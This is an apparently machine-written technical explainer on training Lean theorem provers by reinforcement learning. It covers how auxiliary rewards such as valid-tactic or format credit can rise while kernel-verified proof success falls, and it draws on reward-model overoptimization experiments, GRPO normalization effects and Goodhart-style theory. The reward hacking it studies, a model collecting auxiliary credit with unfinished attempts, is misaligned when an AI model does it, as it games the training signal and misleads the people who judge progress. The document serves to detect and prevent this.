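# Comparing auxiliary reward with kernel-verified success while a theorem prover is trained

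## The two signals: auxiliary reward and the kernel's verdict

Neural theorem proving uses language models to write mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle and Coq, do the checking. Developers typically train the model first on existing proofs and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes high-reward attempts more likely.

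The obvious reward is 1 for a proof that the proof assistant accepts and 0 for anything else. This reward is sparse. On a hard theorem every attempt may fail, and identical zeros don't show which attempt came closest. Some developers therefore add auxiliary reward, which means any training reward other than the one for an accepted proof, such as a little credit for valid intermediate steps or for output in the right format. However, a model may learn to collect this credit without proving more theorems. Since the proof assistant checks every attempt anyway, a training team can record its verdict beside the auxiliary reward and watch whether the two rise and fall together. The auxiliary reward is then a proxy, a signal that training optimizes, and the verdict is the gold signal, which is trusted more and used to judge the result.

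### One theorem in Lean

Lean is a programming language and theorem prover. Its logic is dependent type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof is a term (an expression) of that type. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal case: from a hypothesis `h` that a = b, the term `h.symm` proves b = a. For longer proofs, users often write tactics instead of terms. A tactic is a command that transforms the proof state, which consists of the current hypotheses and the goals still to prove. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, print an example with three tactics. The theorem is that moving the line y = −3x + 5 down by 3 units gives y = −3x + 2. With f for the line's function and t for its argument, the theorem and its proof read:

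```
theorem shifted_line (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h : f = fun t => -3 * t + 5) :
    ∀ t, f t - 3 = -3 * t + 2 := by
  intro t
  rw [h]
  ring
```

| Tactic | Effect | Goal afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | | `∀ t, f t - 3 = -3 * t + 2` |
| `intro t` | fixes an arbitrary number t | `f t - 3 = -3 * t + 2` |
| `rw [h]` | replaces f by its definition | `(fun t => -3 * t + 5) t - 3 = -3 * t + 2` |
| `ring` | settles the equation by algebra | no goals |

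Lean processes this text in stages, as described in Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Elaboration then translates the tree into the much simpler core language of the type theory. Lean runs the tactics during this stage, and each tactic produces part of a proof term. Elaboration also uses structures called info trees to record the proof state at each point. Finally, the kernel, a small type checker, checks whether the finished term is a proof of the stated theorem. Lean's manual points out that bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks the terms that tactics produce. *Type Checking in Lean 4* treats tactics as untrusted code.

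Elaboration and kernel checking can give different results for the same attempt. Suppose a model writes `intro t` and `rw [h]`, then stops. Both tactics elaborate without error, so every step counts as valid, but one goal is still open and the theorem remains unproved. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, call a tactic locally sound if it does not appear in Lean's error log, even if it contributes nothing to closing the proof. Local soundness therefore does not establish that the whole sequence proves the theorem.

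### How reinforcement learning trains a prover

A round of training runs as follows in Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, which describes a prover from the company DeepSeek:

1. The team samples 256 theorem statements, and the model writes 32 candidate proofs for each, which makes 8,192 attempts.
2. Lean checks every attempt.
3. Each attempt scores 1 if Lean verifies it and 0 if not.
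4. An optimizer adjusts the model's weights so that the better-scoring attempts become more probable, and the next round starts from the adjusted model.

*Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loop with batches of 1,024 attempts. It gives failures a negative reward instead of zero, and counts an attempt that exceeds the time limit as a failure.

Both teams do the last step with GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a separate value model, typically about as large as the prover itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the value model and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. If a group of G attempts receives rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

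advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. In the basic version every token of the attempt receives this same number. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability; Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20 per cent in either direction. Many runs also subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* gives this penalty a weight of 0.04, while Zhang and colleagues leave it out.

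If Lean accepts one of 32 attempts, the accepted proof gets an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.18, so a rare success dominates the update. If all 32 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. Teams select training theorems with this in mind. Ji and colleagues, for example, kept only statements that their starting model proved in one to four of eight attempts.

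*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the GRPO advantage as depending entirely on an answer's value relative to its peers. A poor attempt can therefore earn a positive advantage if the others in its group score worse. This is harmless when the reward measures only success, because only an accepted proof can outscore a failure. If the score also includes auxiliary reward, one failed proof can outscore another, and the update will then favour the higher-scoring failure.

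### The main kinds of auxiliary reward

Published work on provers contains at least six kinds. One example of each:

- Locally valid tactics: in a failed proof, Kim and Yun score a tactic −0.05 if it comes before the first error and −0.1 from the first error onwards.
- Goals closed: Ji and colleagues tried the score max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before), so a tactic that takes the proof from two open goals to one earns 0.5.
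- Proof length: they also tried a term that counts the tactics, on the view that fewer steps often mean more streamlined reasoning.
- Format: their main runs pay about 0.2 for the format of the output, against about 1.0 for the result of compilation.
- Agreement with a plan: early in training, Ren and colleagues penalized final proofs that left out lemmas from the model's preceding chain of thought.
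- A judge's score: a learned reward model of the kind that *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) develops rates proof steps.

These rewards differ in how closely they track progress. On the three-line proof above, the goals-closed formula gives `intro t` and `rw [h]` 0, because one goal is open before and after each, and gives `ring` 1. But `intro t` is a good first step. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* describes a different difficulty for a judge. A step can be mathematically true but useless for the current goal, while a terse tactic with no explanation can be exactly right. The judge therefore has to assess the step against the proof state rather than by whether the mathematics sounds plausible.

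Auxiliary rewards also differ in which attempts can earn them. Ji and colleagues add their length and goals-closed terms only to proofs that have already passed; a failed attempt gets the plain failure reward. Those terms can change which successful proofs the model prefers, but they cannot rank one failure above another. Kim and Yun instead score tactics to distinguish good steps from bad ones inside failed proofs, where a success-only reward is uninformative. Extra signal is more useful there, but that is also where the model can most easily earn credit without a proof.

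### What to log at each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at some point in training. Four quantities at each checkpoint are enough for the comparison.

The mean auxiliary reward is available directly from the training loop if the team stores it separately from the total reward. If there are several auxiliary terms, each needs its own curve, because a rise in one can hide a fall in another. Kim and Yun plot outcome reward and tactic reward separately.

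The pass rate on training theorems is the share of attempts that the kernel accepts. Some algorithms, including the one Ji and colleagues use, discard groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail. The team should compute the pass rate before applying this filter, because the surviving groups always contain both successes and failures, however good the model is.

The held-out pass rate is the same measurement on theorems that never enter training. MiniF2F is a benchmark of 488 formalized problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, split into two halves of 244. Ren and colleagues used problems from one half in their training curriculum and reserved the other for evaluation. During training, Ji and colleagues track a validation score computed on a small sample of the training data. A rise in that score indicates that optimization is working, but it is weak evidence of how well the prover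 does on new theorems.

Papers usually report held-out results as pass@k, the share of theorems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Figures are comparable only at the same k. For example, the largest model of Ren and colleagues proves 82.4 per cent of the miniF2F test half at k = 32 and 88.9 per cent at k = 8,192. A large k can also hide a decline. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k for that theorem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p falls from 20 to 10 per cent, pass@32 falls only from 99.9 to 96.6 per cent. The plain pass rate over attempts is more sensitive on theorems that the model can already prove, so it belongs in the training log even if the paper reports pass@32.

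The KL distance is the square root of the KL divergence of the current model from its starting point, and it measures how far training has moved the model. Training steps are a poor substitute, since a higher learning rate moves the model further in the same number of steps. Estimating the divergence takes little compute. Each token in a sampled proof attempt contributes q − log q − 1, where q is the starting model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. Summing these values over each attempt and averaging over attempts gives the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* uses the same per-token estimator, which is never negative, in its penalty. The starting model has to stay fixed. The iterative variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference model with the current one at the start of every iteration, so the divergence in its penalty does not measure how far the model has moved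 over the whole run.

### When the total rises and proofs fall

A simple way to combine the signals is to give each attempt the reward

K + λA,

where K is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 otherwise, A is the auxiliary reward and λ is its weight. The format reward of Ji and colleagues has roughly this shape, with λ around 0.2. Averaged over attempts, K is the pass rate.

The optimizer maximizes the sum. The formula does not tie A to K, so A can rise while K falls, and the sum still increases if λ times the gain in A exceeds the loss in K. The following numbers are invented and use λ = 0.5.

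| Training step | Mean A | Mean K (training pass rate) | Total, K + 0.5A | Held-out pass rate | KL distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 2 |
| 400 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 600 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 6 |

Up to step 200, the auxiliary reward and the pass rate improve together. From step 200 to step 600, total reward rises another 0.14, because the auxiliary term adds 0.21 and lost proofs subtract 0.07. This looks like steady progress on a plot of total reward, but by the end the model proves fewer held-out theorems than it did before training.

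Reducing λ limits the auxiliary reward's influence in a plain sum, but under GRPO it can fail to do so on hard theorems. If all attempts in a group fail, K is 0 for each of them and the rewards are just λA, so the auxiliary reward alone determines the update. The advantage formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Both scale with λ, so λ cancels. Apart from the effect of the small constant that many implementations add to the denominator, a weight of 0.01 then produces the same advantages as a weight of 0.5. Kim and Yun avoid this by normalizing the outcome reward on its own, then adding a tactic term without dividing it by a standard deviation. In a group without successes, their valid tactics get −0.05 and their invalid ones −0.1, so the tactic signal stays as small as they set it.

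### Why the verdict serves as gold

Checking an auxiliary reward requires a more trustworthy signal. In many applications of language models, that signal is expensive because it has to come from people. In theorem proving, the training loop already produces it. Kim and Yun allow Lean 15 seconds per attempt, and the same call returns both the kernel's verdict and the information they use to compute tactic rewards, with almost no extra computation. A team can therefore measure success with the kernel's verdict on every training attempt, not just on an occasional sample.

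The verdict is also repeatable: the same proof, checked with the same versions of Lean and its library, gets the same result at step 0 and at step 10,000, so a change in the curve reflects a change in the model. Time limits are the main practical exception. A slow proof may pass on one machine and time out on another, which is a reason to keep the limit and the hardware constant across checkpoints. Outsiders can also repeat the check, since the kernel is small and Lean's manual lists independent re-implementations in Rust and in Lean itself.

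Most importantly, the kernel's verdict does not depend on a learned model. A reward model estimates quality from the examples it has seen, and a prover under training may drift towards proofs unlike those examples. The kernel applies the rules of the type theory to each term, however unusual the proof. Its verdict covers only the statement as formalized and the checks that the team ran, a limit that Lean's guidance on validating proofs explains in detail. False acceptances also occur, as with the kernel bug that Lean (2026) fixed in July.

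## Experiments that measured a proxy reward model against a gold one

The idea of plotting a proxy and a gold signal against the distance a model has moved comes from research on chatbots, which are often trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot, called the policy, to give answers with high predicted scores. The reward model only approximates what people want, so beyond some point answers can get worse as their scores rise. Finding that point with human raters would be expensive, because they would have to rate answers from many checkpoints.

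### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a model stand in for the raters. Their experiment has five steps:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters serves as the gold standard, and its scores count as the truth.
2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred.
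3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from 90,000 of these labels. The rest serve for validation. The small models are the proxies.
4. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters optimizes its answers against one proxy. The gold score plays no part in this step.
5. The team scores the resulting answers with both models and plots both scores against d, the KL distance from the initial policy.

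*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is much larger than the proxies to imitate how real human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

Both scores rise at first, but then the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising, which is overoptimization. This pattern holds on average, but individual prompts can depart from it. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, it was a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55.

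### Two fitted formulas

Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy in two ways. The first, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. The KL divergence from the initial policy is then log n − (n − 1)/n, and its square root, d, is 2.4 for n = 1,000 and 3.2 for n = 60,000. The second, reinforcement learning with PPO, changes the weights.

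The gain in gold score over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score, followed a different formula in each case:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The team fitted the constants α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain.

The team chose both formulas empirically, by trying several shapes and keeping those that fitted best. It chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula also extrapolated well from small to larger distances, but this is weaker evidence because the team had already seen the larger distances when it chose the shape. The reinforcement-learning formula must fail near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.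 Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this but gave substantially worse extrapolation. The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, although that score grows roughly in proportion to d.

### Locating the peak

The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve is

R′(d) = α − β − β log d.

It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the gold score peaks at

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

At this point β log d* equals α − β, so the height of the peak is R(d*) = d*(α − (α − β)) = βd*. The slope keeps falling as d grows, so there is only one peak. The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.72) times d*.

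With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve runs as follows.

| KL distance d | Gain in gold score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 (peak) | 3.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 0 |

This curve is flat enough near its peak that the gain stays within 10 per cent of its maximum between d = 7 and d = 15, so a team that stops somewhat early or late loses little. However, the peak is hard to forecast from early checkpoints because its location depends exponentially on α/β. If α were 0.9 instead of 1, the peak would move from d = 10.3 to d = 7.4 and its height would drop from 3.1 to 2.2.

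### Why the gold score falls

An inaccurate proxy does not always make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. Gao and colleagues show that the gold score rises, on average, by a fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of any increase in the proxy score, or by half if the two variances are equal. The gold score therefore keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. A simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) illustrates this with a proxy whose correlation with the gold score is 0.5. Picking the best of 4,096 candidates by this proxy yielded 50.2 per cent of the gain available from a perfect verifier.

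Gao and colleagues instead attribute the fall mainly to the policy drifting towards answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy rewards length without limit, even after more text stops helping. In their interpretation, noise mostly lowers α relative to the growth of the proxy score, while drift is mostly responsible for β. Because noise alone can widen the gap between proxy and gold scores, a widening gap is weaker evidence of trouble than a falling gold score.

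### Proxy size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not improve it.

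The experiments compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it performed better to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Adding a KL penalty to the reward increased the proxy score at a given distance but did not raise the attainable gold score, so the gap between them grew. The penalty's effect on the gold score was similar to that of stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, and they ran their other experiments without the penalty.

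In these experiments, reinforcement learning also moved the policy much farther in KL distance than best-of-n sampling did for a comparable effect, so values of d are comparable only between runs that use the same optimization method.

Retraining the proxy on fresh labels during the run should delay the decline. If the team retrains it k times at equal distances, and α and β stay constant, the formula becomes d(α − β log d + β log k). The peak is then k times as high and occurs at k times the distance. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when k is large.

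### Later measurements

Some newer methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives IPO and SLiC, train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested all three on summarizing Reddit posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The gold signal was each model's win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

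Win rates again rose and then fell with distance. When the constraint on distance was loose, the models often did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data. The formula d(α − β log d) fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the first formula. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for a logarithmic term. However, the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes harm at high KL budgets as inevitable, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

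The smallest model in these experiments overoptimized almost immediately, whereas Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly matters. The results probably differ because a policy trained with DPO also acts as its own implicit reward model, so a smaller policy is also a weaker proxy. Gao and colleagues varied the two sizes separately. Rafailov and colleagues also found that training loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward had little relation to the win rate, so monitoring them could not have revealed the decline.

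Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examined how the amount of data and the distance interact. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gold gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, d²),

where M is the number of comparisons available for training the proxy. The gain rises in proportion to d until d reaches about √log M, and after that only more data can raise it. Returns to data diminish quickly: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M from 2.5 to 3.6.

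Aouad and colleagues tested their data term with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variance in the peak gold score, against 99.0 per cent for log M and 80.3 per cent for √M. These figures show diminishing returns but barely distinguish √log M from log M. The advantage of √log M was clearer with the two larger proxies. All the tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and the paper leaves policy training to future work, so it does not retest the reinforcement-learning formula of 2022.

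### Rewards with several components

Provers are often trained on a combination of several auxiliary reward terms. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied combined rewards in dialogue in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations and gave it two rewards. One was METEOR, a formula that scores how closely a reply matches a reference reply in wording, synonyms and phrasing. The other came from a classifier that checks whether the two replies have the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic text metrics as the gold reward.

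Training on either reward alone made the gold score rise and then fall. Moskovitz and colleagues call the reward value where the gold score peaks the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the gold score as a function of both rewards, and its maximum was not at the proxy points found by training on each reward alone. The two rewards are correlated, so raising one changes how far the other can rise before the gold score falls. A safe level measured with one auxiliary term may therefore be wrong after the team adds a second.

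Their remedy is to aim each reward at its proxy point instead of maximizing it. The most successful variant keeps the policy as close as possible to the initial model while holding every reward at its threshold. During training, the algorithm raises a reward's weight when the reward is below its threshold and lowers it when the reward is above. This gave better gold scores than PPO with fixed weights when both methods were allowed ten preliminary runs for tuning. Thresholds set 10 per cent too high or too low gave worse final results. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same approach to a single learned reward model and takes the most conservative proxy point from several runs.

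The evidence comes from one dataset and a small model. The method also needs some access to the gold signal to find the thresholds, which is a drawback in dialogue but not for a prover.

### Mapping the setup onto a prover

The parts of these experiments correspond to parts of a prover's training run, some more closely than others.

| Reward-model experiment | Prover | How well it matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
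| Prompt and answer | Theorem statement and proof attempt | Well |
| Gold reward model | Kernel's verdict | Partly: the verdict is also in the training reward, and is either 0 or 1 |
| Proxy reward model | Auxiliary reward | Well for a learned judge, loosely for a fixed rule |
| Distance d from the initial policy | KL distance from the starting prover | Same quantity |
| PPO, mostly without a KL penalty | Often GRPO, with or without a penalty | Loosely: α and β may differ |
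| Number of comparisons M | Training data of a learned judge | No counterpart for a fixed rule |
| Best-of-n sampling by proxy score | Sampling k proofs and checking each | Poorly: the kernel does the selecting |

The last row means the best-of-n formula has little use here, since more samples can only raise the chance that the kernel accepts one. The formula could become relevant if a learned judge picked which partial proofs to continue during a search.

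A larger difference is that the kernel's verdict is part of the reward, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiment the gold score influenced the policy only through the labels used to train the proxy. With a reward of K + λA, the pass rate can fall by at most λ times the gain in A before the average total reward falls. If λ is 0.2 and A rises from 0.3 to 1, the pass rate can fall by at most 14 percentage points. This limit applies to the training theorems, and even there it is not guaranteed, because GRPO does not maximize the average total reward exactly. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive more general conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls, and other theoretical work proves when an optimizer should stop.

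This limit gives no protection when every attempt at a theorem fails, because the auxiliary reward alone then determines GRPO's update. Training on very hard theorems therefore most closely resembles the reward-model experiments.

The pass rate is also bounded between 0 and 1, so a prover's curve has to flatten near both ends. Gao and colleagues' formula falls without limit as d grows, but a prover that starts at 30 per cent can lose at most 30 points. The win rates that Rafailov and colleagues measured are also bounded, and the formula still fitted them over the distances they observed. The formula may therefore describe the middle of a prover's curve, provided that the team fits the change in pass rate since the start.

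Many auxiliary rewards are fixed rules, so they have no training data for the policy to drift away from. A count of valid tactics is as accurate at d = 10 as at d = 0, but its correlation with finished proofs can still weaken. Early in training, attempts with many valid tactics may tend to be closest to a proof, but a model can later learn to add valid tactics that achieve nothing. METEOR is also a fixed formula, and the gold score rose and then fell when Moskovitz and colleagues optimized it, so this pattern does not require a learned proxy. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) likewise builds rewards from length, repetition and relevance to the query, and checks whether a gold reward model's score rises with them during training. The findings on proxy size and on M apply only to learned judges. A team can postpone the decline by retraining a judge on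 new proof attempts, but has to rewrite a faulty rule.

Finally, even a modest project collects many gold measurements if every attempt gets a verdict. The run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* made an estimated 199,662 calls to the verifier of the programming language Dafny, about twice the number of comparisons that Gao and colleagues generated. But the run's published curves show a staged reward computed from the verifier's output, on both training and validation problems. According to the thesis, such a curve measures optimization of the verifier pipeline and not necessarily progress on the original tasks. A proxy–gold plot needs a separate line for full success. Process-reward experiments can be even stricter. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses an exact oracle for individual steps, whereas Gao and colleagues used a learned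 gold model.

If the attempts were independent, a batch of 8,192 attempts with a pass rate of 30 per cent would have a standard error of only half a percentage point. But each batch contains different theorems. If the pass rates of individual theorems have a standard deviation of 30 points, drawing 256 new theorems for each batch adds an error of about 2 points, which could hide a shallow decline like the one found just after the peak. Measuring every checkpoint on the same theorems removes this source of error.

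### Which parts of the curve to expect

The following predictions for provers are inferred from experiments on dialogue and summarization. Auxiliary reward and verified success are likely to rise together early in training whenever the two are related at the start. A widening gap between them is also likely, because noise is enough to cause one. Verified success could plausibly peak and then decline if the model can keep raising the auxiliary reward in ways that do not help to finish proofs. This is most plausible on theorems that the model rarely proves. The peak will probably be broad, and its position will depend on all the auxiliary terms together.

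There is little reason to expect the logarithmic formula to hold precisely, or to use values of α and β from chatbots to predict where a prover will peak. The finding that policy size hardly matters is also uncertain in this setting, because it comes from two models and a separate learned proxy. A KL penalty may only slow the run down.

For some provers, the pass rate may fall while the model learns the format and then start to rise again, a pattern that neither formula allows. A format reward has a maximum, and once every attempt earns it, the reward no longer affects GRPO's update. Only the kernel's verdict and any remaining auxiliary terms then drive training. If the pass rate does recover, a team that stopped training at the first decline would have stopped too early.

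## Theory of when auxiliary gain costs proofs

When a team adds λA to the kernel's verdict K, two gradients determine whether the pass rate rises or falls at a given moment, and elementary calculus gives the exact condition for a fall. Other theoretical work explains why the pass rate may start to fall only after a period of progress, and what a team can learn from the signals it records.

### An elementary derivation

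The following derivation is textbook calculus rather than a published result about provers. Let K and A now stand for expected values, so K is the pass rate and A is the mean auxiliary reward. Both depend on the model's weights θ. The gradient g_K points in the direction in which K rises fastest, and its length |g_K| is the rate of that rise. The gradient g_A does the same for A. Gradient ascent on K + λA moves the weights at the velocity

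dθ/dt = g_K + λg_A.

By the chain rule, the pass rate and the total then change at the rates

dK/dt = |g_K|² + λ g_K·g_A,

d(K + λA)/dt = |g_K + λg_A|² ≥ 0.

The total never falls. The pass rate falls exactly when the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is below −|g_K| / (λ|g_A|).

Suppose |g_K| = 0.02, |g_A| = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and the cosine between g_K and g_A is −0.5. Then |g_K|² is 0.0004 and λ g_K·g_A is −0.0005, so the pass rate changes by −0.0001 per unit of training time. Other weights give the following rates.

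| λ | Change in pass rate K | Change in auxiliary reward A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0004 | −0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | −0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.0021 | 0.12 |

Since the total cannot fall, A must rise whenever K falls. The auxiliary curve therefore always looks healthy while the model is losing proofs.

Conflicting gradients lower the pass rate only when λ and the conflict are both large enough. At λ = 0.1 the pass rate falls only if the cosine is below −0.4, and at any λ below 0.04 it rises whatever the angle. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) investigates the cosine as a signal of when an auxiliary objective helps the main one. It proves that its method converges to critical points of the main task, where the main gradient is zero. Plain ascent on K + λA has no such guarantee. It stops where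 g_K = −λg_A, and unless both gradients are zero there, removing the auxiliary term would let the pass rate rise again.

### Rare proofs make g_K small

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero when the standard deviation of its reward is small, whatever the average reward. If the reward is the kernel's verdict of 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50 per cent, about 0.1 at a pass rate of 1 per cent, and about 0.01 at a pass rate of 0.01 per cent.

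Auxiliary reward can still vary widely between failed attempts, so g_A need not shrink with g_K. If |g_K| in the example drops from 0.02 to 0.002 and nothing else changes, the largest harmless λ drops from 0.08 to 0.008. Optimizers such as Adam do not correct this, because they rescale the gradient of a whole batch. According to the paper, prompts with little variation in reward still contribute negligibly compared with the others.

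The gradient also vanishes when the model almost always succeeds. If auxiliary pressure then lowers the pass rate from 99.9 per cent, the verdict varies more, and g_K can grow and oppose a further fall. If the pass rate instead falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the verdict varies less and this opposition weakens, so lasting damage is more likely on hard theorems.

### Finite steps, noise and GRPO

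The formula for dK/dt gives only the first-order effect of a training step. Real steps are finite, and a large one can lower even the total. Random error in an unbiased gradient estimate doesn't change the expected first-order effect, but any single step may raise or lower K. Noise also makes slow declines hard to detect. If the pass rate falls by 0.0001 per unit of time, it takes 50 units to lose half a percentage point, which is about the sampling error of one large batch.

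GRPO also changes the direction of the update. It divides each theorem's rewards by their standard deviation, so theorems whose rewards vary little get more weight than they have in the average total. The guarantee that the total never falls therefore no longer applies.

The same division determines how much each reward influences the update for a single theorem. For large groups, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between one component of the reward and the advantage. If the components are uncorrelated with each other, it equals the component's standard deviation divided by that of the total. Take λ = 0.5 and an auxiliary reward with a standard deviation of 0.3:

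| Pass rate on the theorem | Correlation of advantage with verdict | Correlation of advantage with auxiliary reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.98 |

The imbalance is greater in groups of realistic size. With 32 attempts per group and a pass rate of 1 per cent, about 72 per cent of groups contain no success, and the auxiliary reward alone determines the advantage in those groups.

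Ichihara and colleagues observed the effect in English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered the accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, an output that contained no Japanese scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6 per cent of comparisons.

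Their remedy is to normalize each reward separately before adding them, and *GDPO* (2026) does the same. This raised the judge's preference to 68.8 per cent, but it suits a prover less well because it gives both rewards about equal influence, while a prover team wants the verdict to dominate. It also cancels any λ applied beforehand, so a team that normalizes separately should apply λ afterwards, to the normalized auxiliary term. Separate normalization does not help when every attempt fails.

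### Why true reward can rise first and fall later

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for a peak in the true reward. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper's setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly chooses actions that move it between a finite number of states. Each policy is described by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, so it is a linear function of the occupancy measure.

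The possible lists form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in it. The distance between a proxy and the true reward is the angle between their directions after both are projected onto the space that contains the polytope. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

An invented example with one theorem and three kinds of proof attempt shows how a gain in auxiliary reward can reduce proof success. Training maximizes only the auxiliary reward, always moving in the direction that increases it fastest.

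| Kind of attempt | Verdict | Auxiliary reward | Share at start | Share at turning point | Share at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished proof | 1 | 0.6 | 33% | 40% | 0% |
| Many valid tactics, unfinished | 0 | 0.9 | 33% | 60% | 100% |
| Immediate failure | 0 | 0 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The angle between the two rewards is about 79 degrees. At first, the policy gains auxiliary reward mainly by reducing immediate failures, and some of their share goes to finished proofs, so the pass rate rises from 33 to 40 per cent. Once no immediate failures remain, the path has reached a face of the polytope and has to turn. The policy can then gain more auxiliary reward only by replacing finished proofs with unfinished attempts, so the pass rate falls to zero.

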